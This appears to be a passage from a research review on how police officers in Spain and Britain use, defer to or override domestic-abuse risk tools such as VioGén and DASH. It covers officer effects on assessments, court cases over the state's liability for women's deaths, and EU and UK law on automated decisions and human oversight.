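A risk interview gives officers much more information than a written scenario, because they hear the woman's voice, see her injuries and may have met the man. That should make independent judgement easier. But officers also turn what she said into yes-or-no answers before the risk level appears, and may then regard the level as a summary of a judgement they have already made. None of the police experiments includes this step, so they can't show whether filling in the form makes officers more willing to accept its result.

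The largest difference between the experiments and police work may be how often people use the tool. Participants in the police experiments used an unfamiliar system three or eight times, while a Spanish officer may see hundreds of VioGén results. Most will be low or medium risk, and most of those women will not report another attack, so the tool will seem reliable even if it ranks women by danger only slightly better than chance. The students in the 1999 flight simulation had a similar experience, since their aid was usually right. Selten and colleagues call for research on how repeated use of a seemingly reliable system changes the way officials treat its advice.

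## Why do officers keep or change a risk level, and are their changes right?

Researchers who accompany police on shift have found that officers make many of their judgments before there is a risk level. They decide whether a quarrel counts as domestic abuse, which questions to ask and what to write down. In a system that calculates the risk level from the answers, such as VioGén, these decisions can change the level without an override, so the officer is counted as agreeing with the tool.

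Most of the detailed evidence comes from England and Wales, where officers choose the DASH grade themselves. It shows how police collect answers and what raises or lowers a grade, but it is only indirect evidence of how Spanish officers react to a risk level shown on a screen.

### Whether to fill in a form, and about whom

*The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse* (Myhill, Hohl and Johnson, 2023) draws on about 580 hours of observation in six forces between 2012 and 2020. In one case, a neighbour had reported a man behaving threateningly outside his former partner's house. The officer saw no need for a DASH form because there had been no criminal offence, although force policy required the form. Nobody contacted the woman. A few weeks later, she was seriously injured when she jumped from a first-floor window to escape an attack by the man.

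Other officers submitted forms without asking the questions. One told the researchers about doing this when the control room insisted on a DASH for an incident the officer did not consider domestic. The officer would fill in the form from the earlier conversation and make the incident sound low risk, to prove the point. The force's records would then contain a completed assessment with a grade that matched the answers.

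In Elverum, Norway, a man stalked a woman for about a year after one brief date, and then killed her. Police had failed to assess the risk to her. It was doubtful whether the two counted as partners, and police did not recognise stalking without physical contact as violence. They therefore used neither the partner violence tool nor the separate one for stalking. Official reviews in Norway have also found signs that officers' ideas about "undignified" victims and "unusual" perpetrators affect how they handle cases.

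An officer may also assess the wrong person. *Project Bright Light Transforming the police response to domestic abuse* (Robinson, Hohl and colleagues, 2025) examined 153 domestic abuse files that Avon and Somerset Police closed in October 2024. In 23 of them, the person listed as the victim was the main abuser in a longer pattern of violence. Officers usually noticed this. But the DASH questions are for the victim, so an officer who missed it would be assessing the danger to the abuser.

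### What happens to the victim's answers

During one DASH interview that the researchers observed, a woman said her partner had strangled her. The officer asked whether he had "just grabbed her" or squeezed tightly, and she confirmed he had squeezed. The officer recorded the answer as "no" and later told colleagues that the man had grabbed her by the throat.

In the invented VioGén scoring used earlier, attempted strangulation adds four points, which would raise that woman from high risk to extreme. If the officer recorded "no" and accepted the resulting high level, the file would show that the officer agreed with the tool, even though the officer had left out the fact that would have led to constant protection. An auditor could discover this only by comparing the form with a recording or statement.

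The researchers also saw answers change in less obvious ways. One officer asked, "he doesn't control you, does he?", which invites a no. A woman in another case said no when asked whether her former partner "constantly" harassed her, because the harassment wasn't constant. She then described at least two worrying incidents, including one in which he waited outside a male friend's house, but the officer recorded the no and left the incidents out of the written notes. Most officers wrote answers in a notebook and typed them up later in the shift, and the final version often did not match what the researchers remembered hearing.

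Some officers skipped questions they thought irrelevant and marked them "no". This can be harmless. One officer interviewing an elderly woman with early dementia, whose son seemed to be having a psychotic episode, sensibly did not ask her about sexual abuse and wrote on the form that the question was inappropriate. But in cases involving a partner or former partner, an officer who skips a question is guessing the answer, and one officer admitted that "you're almost guessing their answer".

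The difference between "no" and a missing answer matters because a missing answer can be a warning sign. Myhill and colleagues cite unpublished research by Hohl, which found that forms with mostly missing or withheld answers looked more like forms with many yes answers than forms with many noes. Some of the women who would not answer were probably playing down serious abuse. In VioGén, "not known" also reminds the officer to find out more, whereas a false "no" makes the question look settled.

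### How much depends on the officer

Myhill and colleagues measured how far answers depend on which officer fills in the form. They used all 118,512 DASH forms that about 3,080 officers in one English force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. For each question, they calculated the share of variation in answers that was between officers rather than between cases handled by the same officer. A share of 0 would mean that all officers tended to record "yes" equally often, and 1 that the answer depended entirely on the officer.

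The last two columns of the table, converted approximately from their results, show how often an officer one standard deviation below or above the average would record a yes. About one officer in six falls below the lower figure, and about one in six falls above the higher figure.

| Question | Yes on all forms | Variation between officers | Officer who records few | Officer who records many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
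| Injury in this incident | 13.9% | 0.07 | 8% | 20% |
| Controlling or very jealous | 20.1% | 0.17 | 9% | 33% |
| Strangling, choking or similar | 8.8% | 0.20 | 3% | 15% |
| Sexual abuse | 4.3% | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Has hurt someone else | 11.0% | 0.32 | 2% | 21% |

Interviewers typically account for 1.5% to 3.2% of the variation in survey answers. Officers accounted for more than that on all 27 DASH questions. They differed least over injuries, which they can often see, and much more over abuse that a victim has to describe. They also accounted for 17% of the variation in the total number of yes answers, which averaged 4.4. With an actuarial tool, such differences would directly affect the score.

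Myhill and colleagues interpret the figures as how much of an answer is explained by the officer rather than the abuse. That goes a little too far, because forces don't assign cases at random, and an officer who works weekend nights or in a specialist unit may meet different victims. But if different cases were the main explanation, officers would probably have differed more over injuries than they did. The observations also show some of the ways officers produce the differences themselves.

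Officers varied more on questions near the end of the form, which would be consistent with officers rushing or stopping early. The researchers couldn't test this because the data did not distinguish a victim's "no" from a refusal or a question the officer never asked.

### Frightened women and the Spanish forms

Spain's interior ministry has long known that victims may understate the danger. In their 2018 book, González Álvarez and colleagues advise officers to ask about violence directly, without judging the woman, and to use her own words. If she says the man made her "feel bad", the officer should ask about feeling bad, not about feeling humiliated. This keeps the officer's wording from influencing her account, but the officer must still turn her answer into a yes or a no.

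On the follow-up form described in the book, the officer recorded how the woman saw her own danger, then answered a control question about whether the woman might be underestimating it. The officer could therefore record disagreement with her without changing her answer or overriding the risk level.

Many of the women Eticas interviewed for its audit were in shock when they reported the violence, and struggled to understand the questions or express themselves clearly. Only 35 percent of the interviewees had been told their risk level. Eticas does not give the number of interviewees in its summary, so it is hard to judge how reliable its percentages are.

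The ministry got much more positive answers from an anonymous survey of women who had reported violence. In it, 78.9 percent gave police the top rating for quality of service, and 30 percent suggested changes, mainly to how police treat victims and to the protection they provide. Women chose whether to respond, and those who felt badly treated may not have done so. The survey may also be compatible with the earlier result, since a woman can be grateful to a kind officer and still have misunderstood the questions.

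### The facts that officers notice

Officers do not give equal weight to all the answers they collect. In *A small constellation* (Robinson, Pinchevsky and Guthrie, 2016), 720 officers from one British and one American force rated 20 risk factors and then chose the five they considered essential. Officers in both countries largely agreed on a few: weapons, strangulation, physical injury and abuse that was getting worse. Only 11 percent of the British officers invited took part, compared with half of the Americans, so the British answers in particular may not be typical.

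The researchers also describe an Australian study in which police filled in a long structured form but based their judgement mainly on the victim's fear, escalation, the number of earlier incidents, and drink or drugs. A short list of facts can predict as well as a long one, so relying on a few isn't necessarily a mistake, but it becomes a problem if officers choose the facts that are easiest to see.

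That appears to have happened with DASH. For *Risk-led policing of domestic abuse and the DASH risk model*, Robinson, Myhill and colleagues (2016) carried out about 120 hours of observation and 35 interviews in one Welsh and two English forces. They found that officers applied the form inconsistently and focused too much on assault and injury and too little on coercive control, in which an abuser dominates a partner through threats, isolation and surveillance. When three forces tested DARA, the replacement form, officers recorded more of this behaviour but did not always raise the grade to match.

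If Spanish officers think the same way, many will want to raise a risk level because of a weapon or an injury. The VioGén form already counts both, so strictly speaking neither is a reason for an override.

### Time, training and feedback

Between January and May 2025, Robinson, Hohl and colleagues held about 30 focus groups and 60 interviews in Avon and Somerset and analysed about 115,000 police records. Domestic abuse made up more than a fifth of the force's work. The share of domestic abuse investigations held by patrol officers, who also answer emergency calls, rose from 34.1 percent in 2022 to 50.9 percent in 2024, while the number of patrol officers fell from 1,160 to 1,116. Recorded cases of coercive and controlling behaviour rose from 918 to 2,375 over the same period.

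An officer with another call waiting has little time to check whether an argument is part of an older pattern. The force's computer systems made this harder, because officers could not easily see the history of a victim and suspect together. Officers tended to treat repeated abuse as separate incidents, which can make each one look minor.

Officers also felt unprepared to judge risk. One said, "We don't get any training", and asked how anyone could know the risk when there was no history to look at. Some could not remember whether they had attended the national domestic abuse course. These accounts come from officers who agreed to talk, in a force that had invited researchers to find its weaknesses, but they help explain why an officer might welcome a computed risk level.

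Another officer described sending in risk forms as "a one-way street", because nobody ever said whether the forms were good or bad. Without feedback, officers may become more confident with experience but no more accurate. An officer who raises a risk level and never learns what happened to the woman can't tell whether the change was right.

Colleagues may change a grade later, too. In *Risk refraction*, Barlow, Walklate and Johnson (2021) identify at least three police assessments of the risk, by the call handler, the officer at the scene and the safeguarding hub. Avon and Somerset, unlike most forces, had no formal second review, but staff routinely questioned the first grade when deciding who should take a case. A reviewer may know more about domestic abuse than the first officer but usually hasn't met the victim, so depends on what that officer wrote.

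### Blame and the effort of disagreeing

Fear of blame can lead officers to raise a risk level or to keep it. Raising the level is safer for an officer who imagines having to explain a death, and Myhill and colleagues saw officers grade cautiously for this kind of reason. But officers can also feel safer keeping the computer's level, because a wrong override would be their own decision. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, argue more generally that seeing algorithms as objective helps people avoid reflecting on their actions and justifying them.

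In Avon and Somerset, officers said they felt an intense responsibility to get cases right. One described going home wondering whether a man would kill the victim. Such worry would lead a conscientious officer to raise the risk level when in doubt. By the rough estimate from later records, Spanish officers raised the level in at least 8 percent of reassessments, which is consistent with both kinds of caution.

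Effort also affects what officers do. Many British officers found it easier to complete a DASH form than to argue with the control room about whether the case needed one. A Spanish officer who disagrees with a level can officially override it and write down the reasons, but changing a doubtful "no" to a "yes" may produce the same level without any explanation. If a force demands longer justifications, it could therefore record fewer overrides while officers change just as many levels by changing answers instead.

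Eticas recommends that officers add a professional justification to every VioGén score, including those they accept. But an officer who had adjusted the answers could still write a justification that matched those answers.

### When the level decides who gets help

When help depends on the risk grade, officers have a reason to choose the grade that provides it. In one case that Myhill and colleagues observed, officers thought the risk was low but graded it medium so that the family could receive bereavement support, because standard cases were effectively closed. Another woman was graded medium although the officer thought she should be high. She feared for her safety and wanted protection, but could not get a panic alarm because the funding covered only high-risk victims.

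The first grade may have been right for the family even though its prediction was wrong. Researchers validating the tool would count it as misjudging the danger, while those studying deference might count it as independent judgement. They would have to ask the officers why they chose that grade.

National guidance to British forces stated that DASH has no cut-off scores. SafeLives, a domestic abuse charity, recommends a threshold of 14 yes answers to agencies other than the police, but some forces adopted it too. Myhill and colleagues found no published evidence to justify it. Some officers nevertheless seemed uneasy about giving a higher grade when a case fell short of 14, and described cases as "high-medium".

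In Spain, raising a level commits the officer's own unit to more work, but officers seem to value that work. In a national survey described by González Álvarez and colleagues, about 90 percent of respondents rated the protective measures as moderately or highly useful, and they rated those for high and extreme risk most useful. Only 2 percent of VioGén's authorised users took part, and officers who think patrols are pointless, or have none to send, may have been less inclined to answer.

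Eticas goes further and asserts that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as there are resources to handle. The ministry could have considered resources when it set the cut-offs. A fixed formula would not respond to a shortage of patrols on a particular night, but the officer filling in the form might.

### Specialists and the follow-up form

González Álvarez and colleagues wrote in 2018 that specialists reassess cases by "their best judgement and experience", which fits much of this evidence. But we can't tell from their remark whether officers influenced the levels through their answers or through overrides, or how often. Nor is it proof that officers caused the unexpected levels on the follow-up form, since a change in the kind of cases reaching police could have had the same effect. The remark is about specialists who may have followed a woman's case for months, so it is weak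 evidence about a patrol officer taking a first report. In the same book, they praise the formula for reducing the subjectivity of tens of thousands of assessors, so the ministry wanted both a uniform calculation and room for experience.

### Whether officers' changes improve prediction

The best police evidence concerns grades that officers chose freely. *Dashing hopes* (2019), the earlier British study led by Turner, found officers' DASH predictions "little better than random". A statistical model that used only the DASH answers did modestly better. Officers therefore seem to have added little to the answers, but the answers were also weak predictors, perhaps partly because of the large differences between officers. Grogger and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

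We can't judge the accuracy of VioGén overrides from British grades, though, because British officers choose a grade freely, while an officer overriding VioGén has seen a level and thinks something about the case makes it wrong. Officers who override might do better than average if they step in only when they know something unusual, or worse if a vivid detail has alarmed them.

The VioGén records are more relevant to the question, but they don't settle it. In the roughly 20,000 instances where officers raised the risk level and no new violence followed, the change could have been unnecessary or could have helped prevent violence.

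In a hypothetical example, a tool rates 1,100 women medium risk. Officers leave 1,000 at that level and raise 100 to high. If all of them received medium-level protection, 150 of the 1,000 (15 percent) and 30 of the 100 (30 percent) would be attacked, so the officers have picked out women at twice the risk. But high-level protection prevents half of the attacks on the 100 women, so 15 of them (15 percent) are attacked. Because the two rates are now equal, the officers appear to have chosen at random, and 85 of their 100 overrides look like false alarms, although 15 of those 85 women would have been attacked without the extra protection.

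A similar distortion affects reductions. Suppose officers lower 100 medium cases to low, and only 8 of these women would have been attacked with medium protection. The officers were right that these women were safer than average. But if 15 are attacked once the patrols stop, the reductions look no better than chance. Lowering the level was harmful even though the officers' prediction was good, because keeping the patrols would have prevented 7 attacks.

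When police keep closer contact after an override, they hear about more minor incidents, which can also make a mistaken override look justified. The same can happen with a tool's high ratings.

Prison and probation staff often use long scored forms and may override the result. Canadian research on one such form, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, has found that staff mostly raised risk levels, and that the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original scores. This is a reason for caution about police overrides. But the forms predict general reoffending rather than attacks on a particular woman, and, as with police overrides, closer supervision afterwards can affect the outcome.

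Comparing officers who often raise risk levels with those who rarely do could better show whether their changes are right. If shifts largely determine who takes a report, then which kind of officer a woman meets is largely chance. Researchers could compare later violence among all the women each group of officers saw, including those whose levels stayed the same. Less violence among women seen by the officers who often raise levels would suggest that the extra overrides, with the protection they bring, prevent harm. The comparison would fail if forces sent the most worrying cases to those officers. Researchers would also need the original answers on the form as well as the final ones, because an officer with few recorded overrides may be changing the answers to get a different level.

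## What human review does the law require, and who answers for a wrong risk level?

Stefany González Escarraman, aged 26, reported her husband at the Guardia Civil station in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, on 17 September 2016. She said he had punched her, and a medical report recorded a bruise under her left eye and scratches on her neck. Her file showed the lowest VioGén risk level, "not appreciated". According to The Star, a judge refused her a protection order, citing the risk level and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her a month after the complaint.

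Her family claimed compensation from the interior ministry. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) quotes the Audiencia Nacional's judgment at length. The court relied heavily on a dissenting opinion from the Council of State, which advises the government on such claims. According to that opinion, officers did not look for witnesses, although the husband's mother had seen the attack, and did not check the husband's past in the Dominican Republic, where he had been a police officer.

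Five days after the complaint, he walked into a council office where his wife was describing the abuse. Staff noted that she trembled, cried and could hardly speak. The Guardia Civil was in contact with that office six days before her death but did not reassess the risk.

Accounts conflict over who set the risk level. Del Pozo Pérez wrote that officers had lowered it, but according to the court, the 2016 rules only let officers raise the automatic result. If they followed those rules, the "not appreciated" rating came from VioGén itself. The upward-only rule therefore existed by 2016, though it may be newer than the 2014 agreement figure. If it also covered reassessments, the apparent reductions in the 2016 and 2017 records probably have another cause, and officers agreed with the tool slightly more often than those records suggest.

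Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid on 11 January 2022, after he had beaten her with a piece of broken furniture. Police noted in their report that she was tired and wanted to go home. An officer entered 35 answers into VioGén, which proposed a low risk level, and police kept it. Her husband left custody the next day. Neighbours later told reporters that nobody had interviewed them.

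A few days later, Hemid obtained a restraining order. Family and friends say her husband moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law says he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that police would do nothing because the score was low. Ministerio de Igualdad (2022) recorded the killing of an unnamed 32-year-old woman in Madrid on 2 March, in a notice that matches Hemid's case. News reports mention no ruling on the state's liability for her death.

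One judge used a low risk level to help justify refusing protection, while another ordered protection despite a low level. If the lawyer's reported remark was accurate, the level limited what police did for Hemid even after the judge ordered protection.

### Why the ministry had to pay

In Spain, people can claim compensation when a public service causes them harm that they had no legal duty to bear. They have to show that the service caused the harm, but they don't formally have to prove that an officer was at fault. However, Molina Sánchez (2026) notes in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* that courts sometimes consider fault indirectly.

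A majority of the Council of State thought Escarraman's family had not shown this, and suggested a claim for judicial error instead. The Audiencia Nacional disagreed in September 2020. It accepted that officers had completed the formal steps, but found enough warning signs in the complaint, the council's report and her statement in court to justify more protection. Courthouse News reports that the court ordered the state to pay €20,000 to each of her parents and €70,000 to each of her two children. The total of €180,000 was less than half of what they had claimed.

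The case did not cover the judge's refusal, because claims about judicial decisions follow a separate procedure, but the court counted the refusal among the causes of the death when it set the compensation. It described the police risk level as specialised information that helps judges but does not bind them.

The court criticised the police assessment but did not check the formula's calculation, although Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the judgment as compensation for a calculation error. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023), in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres*, point out that outsiders could not tell whether the tool had also failed. This made no difference to the family, since the ministry answers for both the tool and the officers. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez add that officers could not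 use the algorithm as an excuse, because they could and should have raised the risk level.

The tool received more attention in the case of Itziar Prats, whose former partner killed their two daughters eight months after she reported him. VioGén had rated the risk as low. In a 2021 opinion, the Council of State found a chain of errors involving the algorithm, the officers who collected the information and the justice system. It stressed that police had used an outdated version of the tool. The state accepted liability without a court judgment.

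Separately, under European human rights law, a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life and failed to take reasonable steps. Families do not have to prove that those steps would certainly have saved the victim. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" risk assessment in domestic violence cases. An officer who asks only the questions on a standard form may not have been proactive, even if the form helped make the assessment comprehensive.

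### How much of the harm the state caused

An officer who underestimates a danger does not commit the attack that follows, so the victim's family has to prove what would have happened with better protection. Molina Sánchez proposes using loss of opportunity, a method Spanish courts already apply in medical cases. The state would pay a share of the full compensation equal to the probability that proper protection would have prevented the harm.

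She calculates that share from the 2019 validation study by López-Ossorio and colleagues, in which 38.7 percent of women without protection suffered new violence, compared with 13.6 percent of women with it. The first rate is 2.85 times the second. Among protected women at high risk, 22.4 percent suffered new violence, so she estimates that 63.8 percent would have done so without protection. The difference is about 41 percentage points, so she would award 41 percent of the damages.

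That subtraction probably gives victims too little. Her figures imply that 638 of 1,000 high-risk women would suffer new violence without protection, and 224 with it. Protection would have spared 414 of the 638, or 65 percent. A woman who claims compensation for an attack is already one of the 638, so 65 percent is the relevant probability. A court that asked only whether protection would more likely than not have prevented the attack would reject her claim at the 41 percent given by subtraction, but award full damages at 65 percent.

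Both figures are uncertain. The study had few women without protection, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their risk. Molina Sánchez also applies one ratio to every risk level, and that ratio is for new violence in general, not killings. For missed warnings of lethal violence, she treats the homicide scale's sensitivity of 84 percent as near-proof that the state could have prevented the harm, although sensitivity measures only how well the scale detects danger.

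Families also lack the records they would need. The 2025 protocol requires officers to explain the main indicators to the woman, but Molina Sánchez writes that in practice victims learn only their risk level and receive a general document about the system. She argues that the ministry, which holds the assessments and patrol records, should have to show that the level was right and that police carried out the measures.

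### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive covers police use of personal data. Article 11 restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Police can make such a decision only if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

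Article 14 of Spain's Organic Law 7/2021 requires a statute or EU law to expressly authorise automated decisions. VioGén's detailed rules are in a ministerial instruction, which is not a statute. The 2004 law on gender violence requires police to take a protocol into account but doesn't mention automated decisions. The ministry therefore relies on its position that the officer, not the system, makes the decision.

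A ruling about credit scores makes that position less secure. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a customer a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

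The judges wanted to close a gap that could leave people with no explanation of their score. The bank could not explain it because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it if calculating it did not count as a decision. A Spanish officer is in much the same position as the bank, because the ministry keeps VioGén's weights secret.

SCHUFA concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not cover police work to prevent crime. The directive's wording is similar enough that a court could apply the same reasoning, but the Court of Justice has yet to decide whether that reasoning extends to police risk tools. In a 2022 case about screening air passengers, the same court required staff to review each automated match individually, using objective criteria, so it clearly expects more than for a person to be formally involved.

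### A 95 percent agreement rate under SCHUFA

A lawyer could argue that 95 percent is "almost all cases" and that officers therefore draw strongly on the tool. The rate alone doesn't prove this, since officers may have reached the same levels independently. A court would need evidence of what officers decide when they haven't seen the tool's level.

The rule that ties protection to the risk level may be better evidence than the rate at which officers follow the tool. Once the level is recorded, officers must apply the measures attached to it. They can raise it for a woman they think is in more danger, so human intervention is at least possible for her. A man whom the tool rates too high is worse off, because officers can confirm the level, and the extra checks on him that come with it, but cannot lower it.

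The ministry could reply that officers shape the result by deciding how to answer the questions. Britain's data protection regulator has taken the view that a process can still be solely automated when a person only enters the data. Answering VioGén's questions takes more judgement than entering data, because an officer has to decide, for example, whether jealousy is extreme. But that judgement covers only the individual answers if the officer never considers whether the resulting risk level makes sense.

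SCHUFA could also apply to judges who receive the level. Magro Servet reports that judges grant 71 percent of requests for protection orders, while The Star reports that 83 percent of active VioGén cases were rated as little risk. Women who request an order are probably in more danger than the average woman in VioGén, but the figures still make it unlikely that judges generally refuse protection because a level is low. The judge in Escarraman's case may have drawn strongly on the level, but the judge in Hemid's case did not.

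If a court extended the SCHUFA ruling to VioGén, Spain could keep the system by passing a statute with proper safeguards. A woman given a low risk level could then have a legal right to ask a person to reconsider it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses of AI in its Annex III. Point 6(a) covers systems that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming the victim of a crime, which is what VioGén does. Another point covers predictions of reoffending.

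Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

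Being aware of automation bias is a modest requirement. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias, so a police force could formally comply while its officers went on accepting wrong risk levels. Spain's rule that officers may only raise the level also fits awkwardly with a power to reverse any output. But the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so the ministry could argue that a one-way override is appropriate when the main aim is to protect victims.

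This applies only if the tool is an AI system, which the Act defines as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and European Commission guidelines from 2025 also exclude basic data processing and simple statistical prediction.

On the ministry's description, VioGén's current formula probably falls outside the definition of AI, but it is a close case. Its designers calculated the weights from past cases, which resembles learning from data, but they then fixed the weights, and the system adds up the answers. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez wrote in 2023 that outsiders could not tell whether VioGén used machine learning, and noted that the ministry had announced in 2020 that it planned to add AI software. A random forest like Durham's HART would almost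 certainly count as AI. The Basque EPV-R almost certainly would not, because an officer could add it up by hand.

The distinction has little to do with whether officers defer to a tool, since an officer can accept a risk level as readily from a simple sum as from a machine-learning model. A police force could even avoid the Act's duties by keeping a simple formula that predicts less well.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the new date for Annex III uses, which include law enforcement, is 2 December 2027. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the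 Digital Omnibus*.

Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, found that the full set of technical standards developers would use to comply was also still unpublished after its deadline. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless a significant design change made the duties apply sooner. Even if VioGén is AI, its present forms might therefore not be subject to the high-risk rules for several years.

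### Meaningful involvement in British law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of the European rule, adding new sections on police decisions to the Data Protection Act 2018. The provisions on automated decisions took effect in early 2026. Under section 50A of the 2018 Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament did not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so in regulations.

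The old law banned police from taking significant decisions by automated means alone unless another law required or authorised them. The new law generally allows such decisions, but police must tell the person affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Police can withhold these safeguards if, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, but a human must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

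Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or sex life. Police can't use it in a significant, solely automated decision unless the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises it. Domestic abuse forms include questions about mental health and sexual violence, so a fully automated grade would probably fall under these limits.

With DASH, the officer chooses the grade, so there is little doubt that a human is involved. This is less certain with DARAT, the tool planned in Hampshire and Thames Valley, because it would propose a level. An officer who reads the file, has time to question the proposed level and can change it is meaningfully involved, even if they nearly always agree with it. An officer who clicks "accept" between emergency calls may not be. Under the law, meaningful involvement depends on how the officer took part,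 which can't be determined from how often officers agree with the tool.

British families have a narrower route to compensation than Spanish ones. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the Supreme Court considered the death of Joanna Michael, whose former partner killed her after police had given her emergency call too low a priority. The court held that police generally owe no duty of care in negligence to protect people from violence by others. But it let her family's human rights claim go to trial, where the question was whether police knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. A low grade on file can show what officers believed, but a court can still find that they should have known of the risk.

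### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies fail to help and also do harm. If people can't reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it gives false reassurance and makes it easier for governments to adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. When a tool fails, the agency and the developer can then blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

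Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, made a similar point in a New York Times report reprinted by The Star: "If the system fails, it's a human error that they aren't monitoring properly." The Escarraman judgment partly fits this pattern. Because officers could have raised the risk level, the court could find the assessment inadequate without asking why the formula had produced that level. The Prats opinion fits less well, since the Council of State criticised the use of an obsolete tool.

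Spanish officers also bear more of the blame for a wrong risk level than of the financial cost. Families claim compensation from the administration, which can recover the money from an officer only for intent or serious negligence. The ministry therefore has a financial reason to fix a poor formula even when a court criticises the officer, but that incentive is weak if few families can prove causation.

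Green opposes leaving decisions to algorithms alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves human decisions. The agency could start using the tool only after public review and approval. Under his proposal, Spain's interior ministry would have to show that officers decide better with VioGén than without it, which no published study has tested.

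People do sometimes oversee algorithms well. Child protection workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that were wrongly low, and in the trial by Grimon and Mills, children came to less harm when teams could see a score. But the Allegheny workers could consult family records, and the trial teams discussed cases together. A patrol officer with one interview often can't do either. These results support Green's demand for evidence about each setting more than they support a general rule that a human must be involved.

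Delay also has drawbacks, because police must still grade cases until a better tool is approved, and the British studies suggest that officers' own grades predict poorly. An imperfect tool could pass Green's test if it improved on what officers do now. But approval could give false reassurance, especially if the public had to judge a formula whose weights remained secret.

Individual review also has a purpose that average accuracy doesn't measure. A woman rated low risk may know something that no question on the form covers, and she needs someone with the power to act on it. Public approval of the tool years earlier would not give her that, and neither would an officer's formal power to raise the level if the officer had no time to listen.
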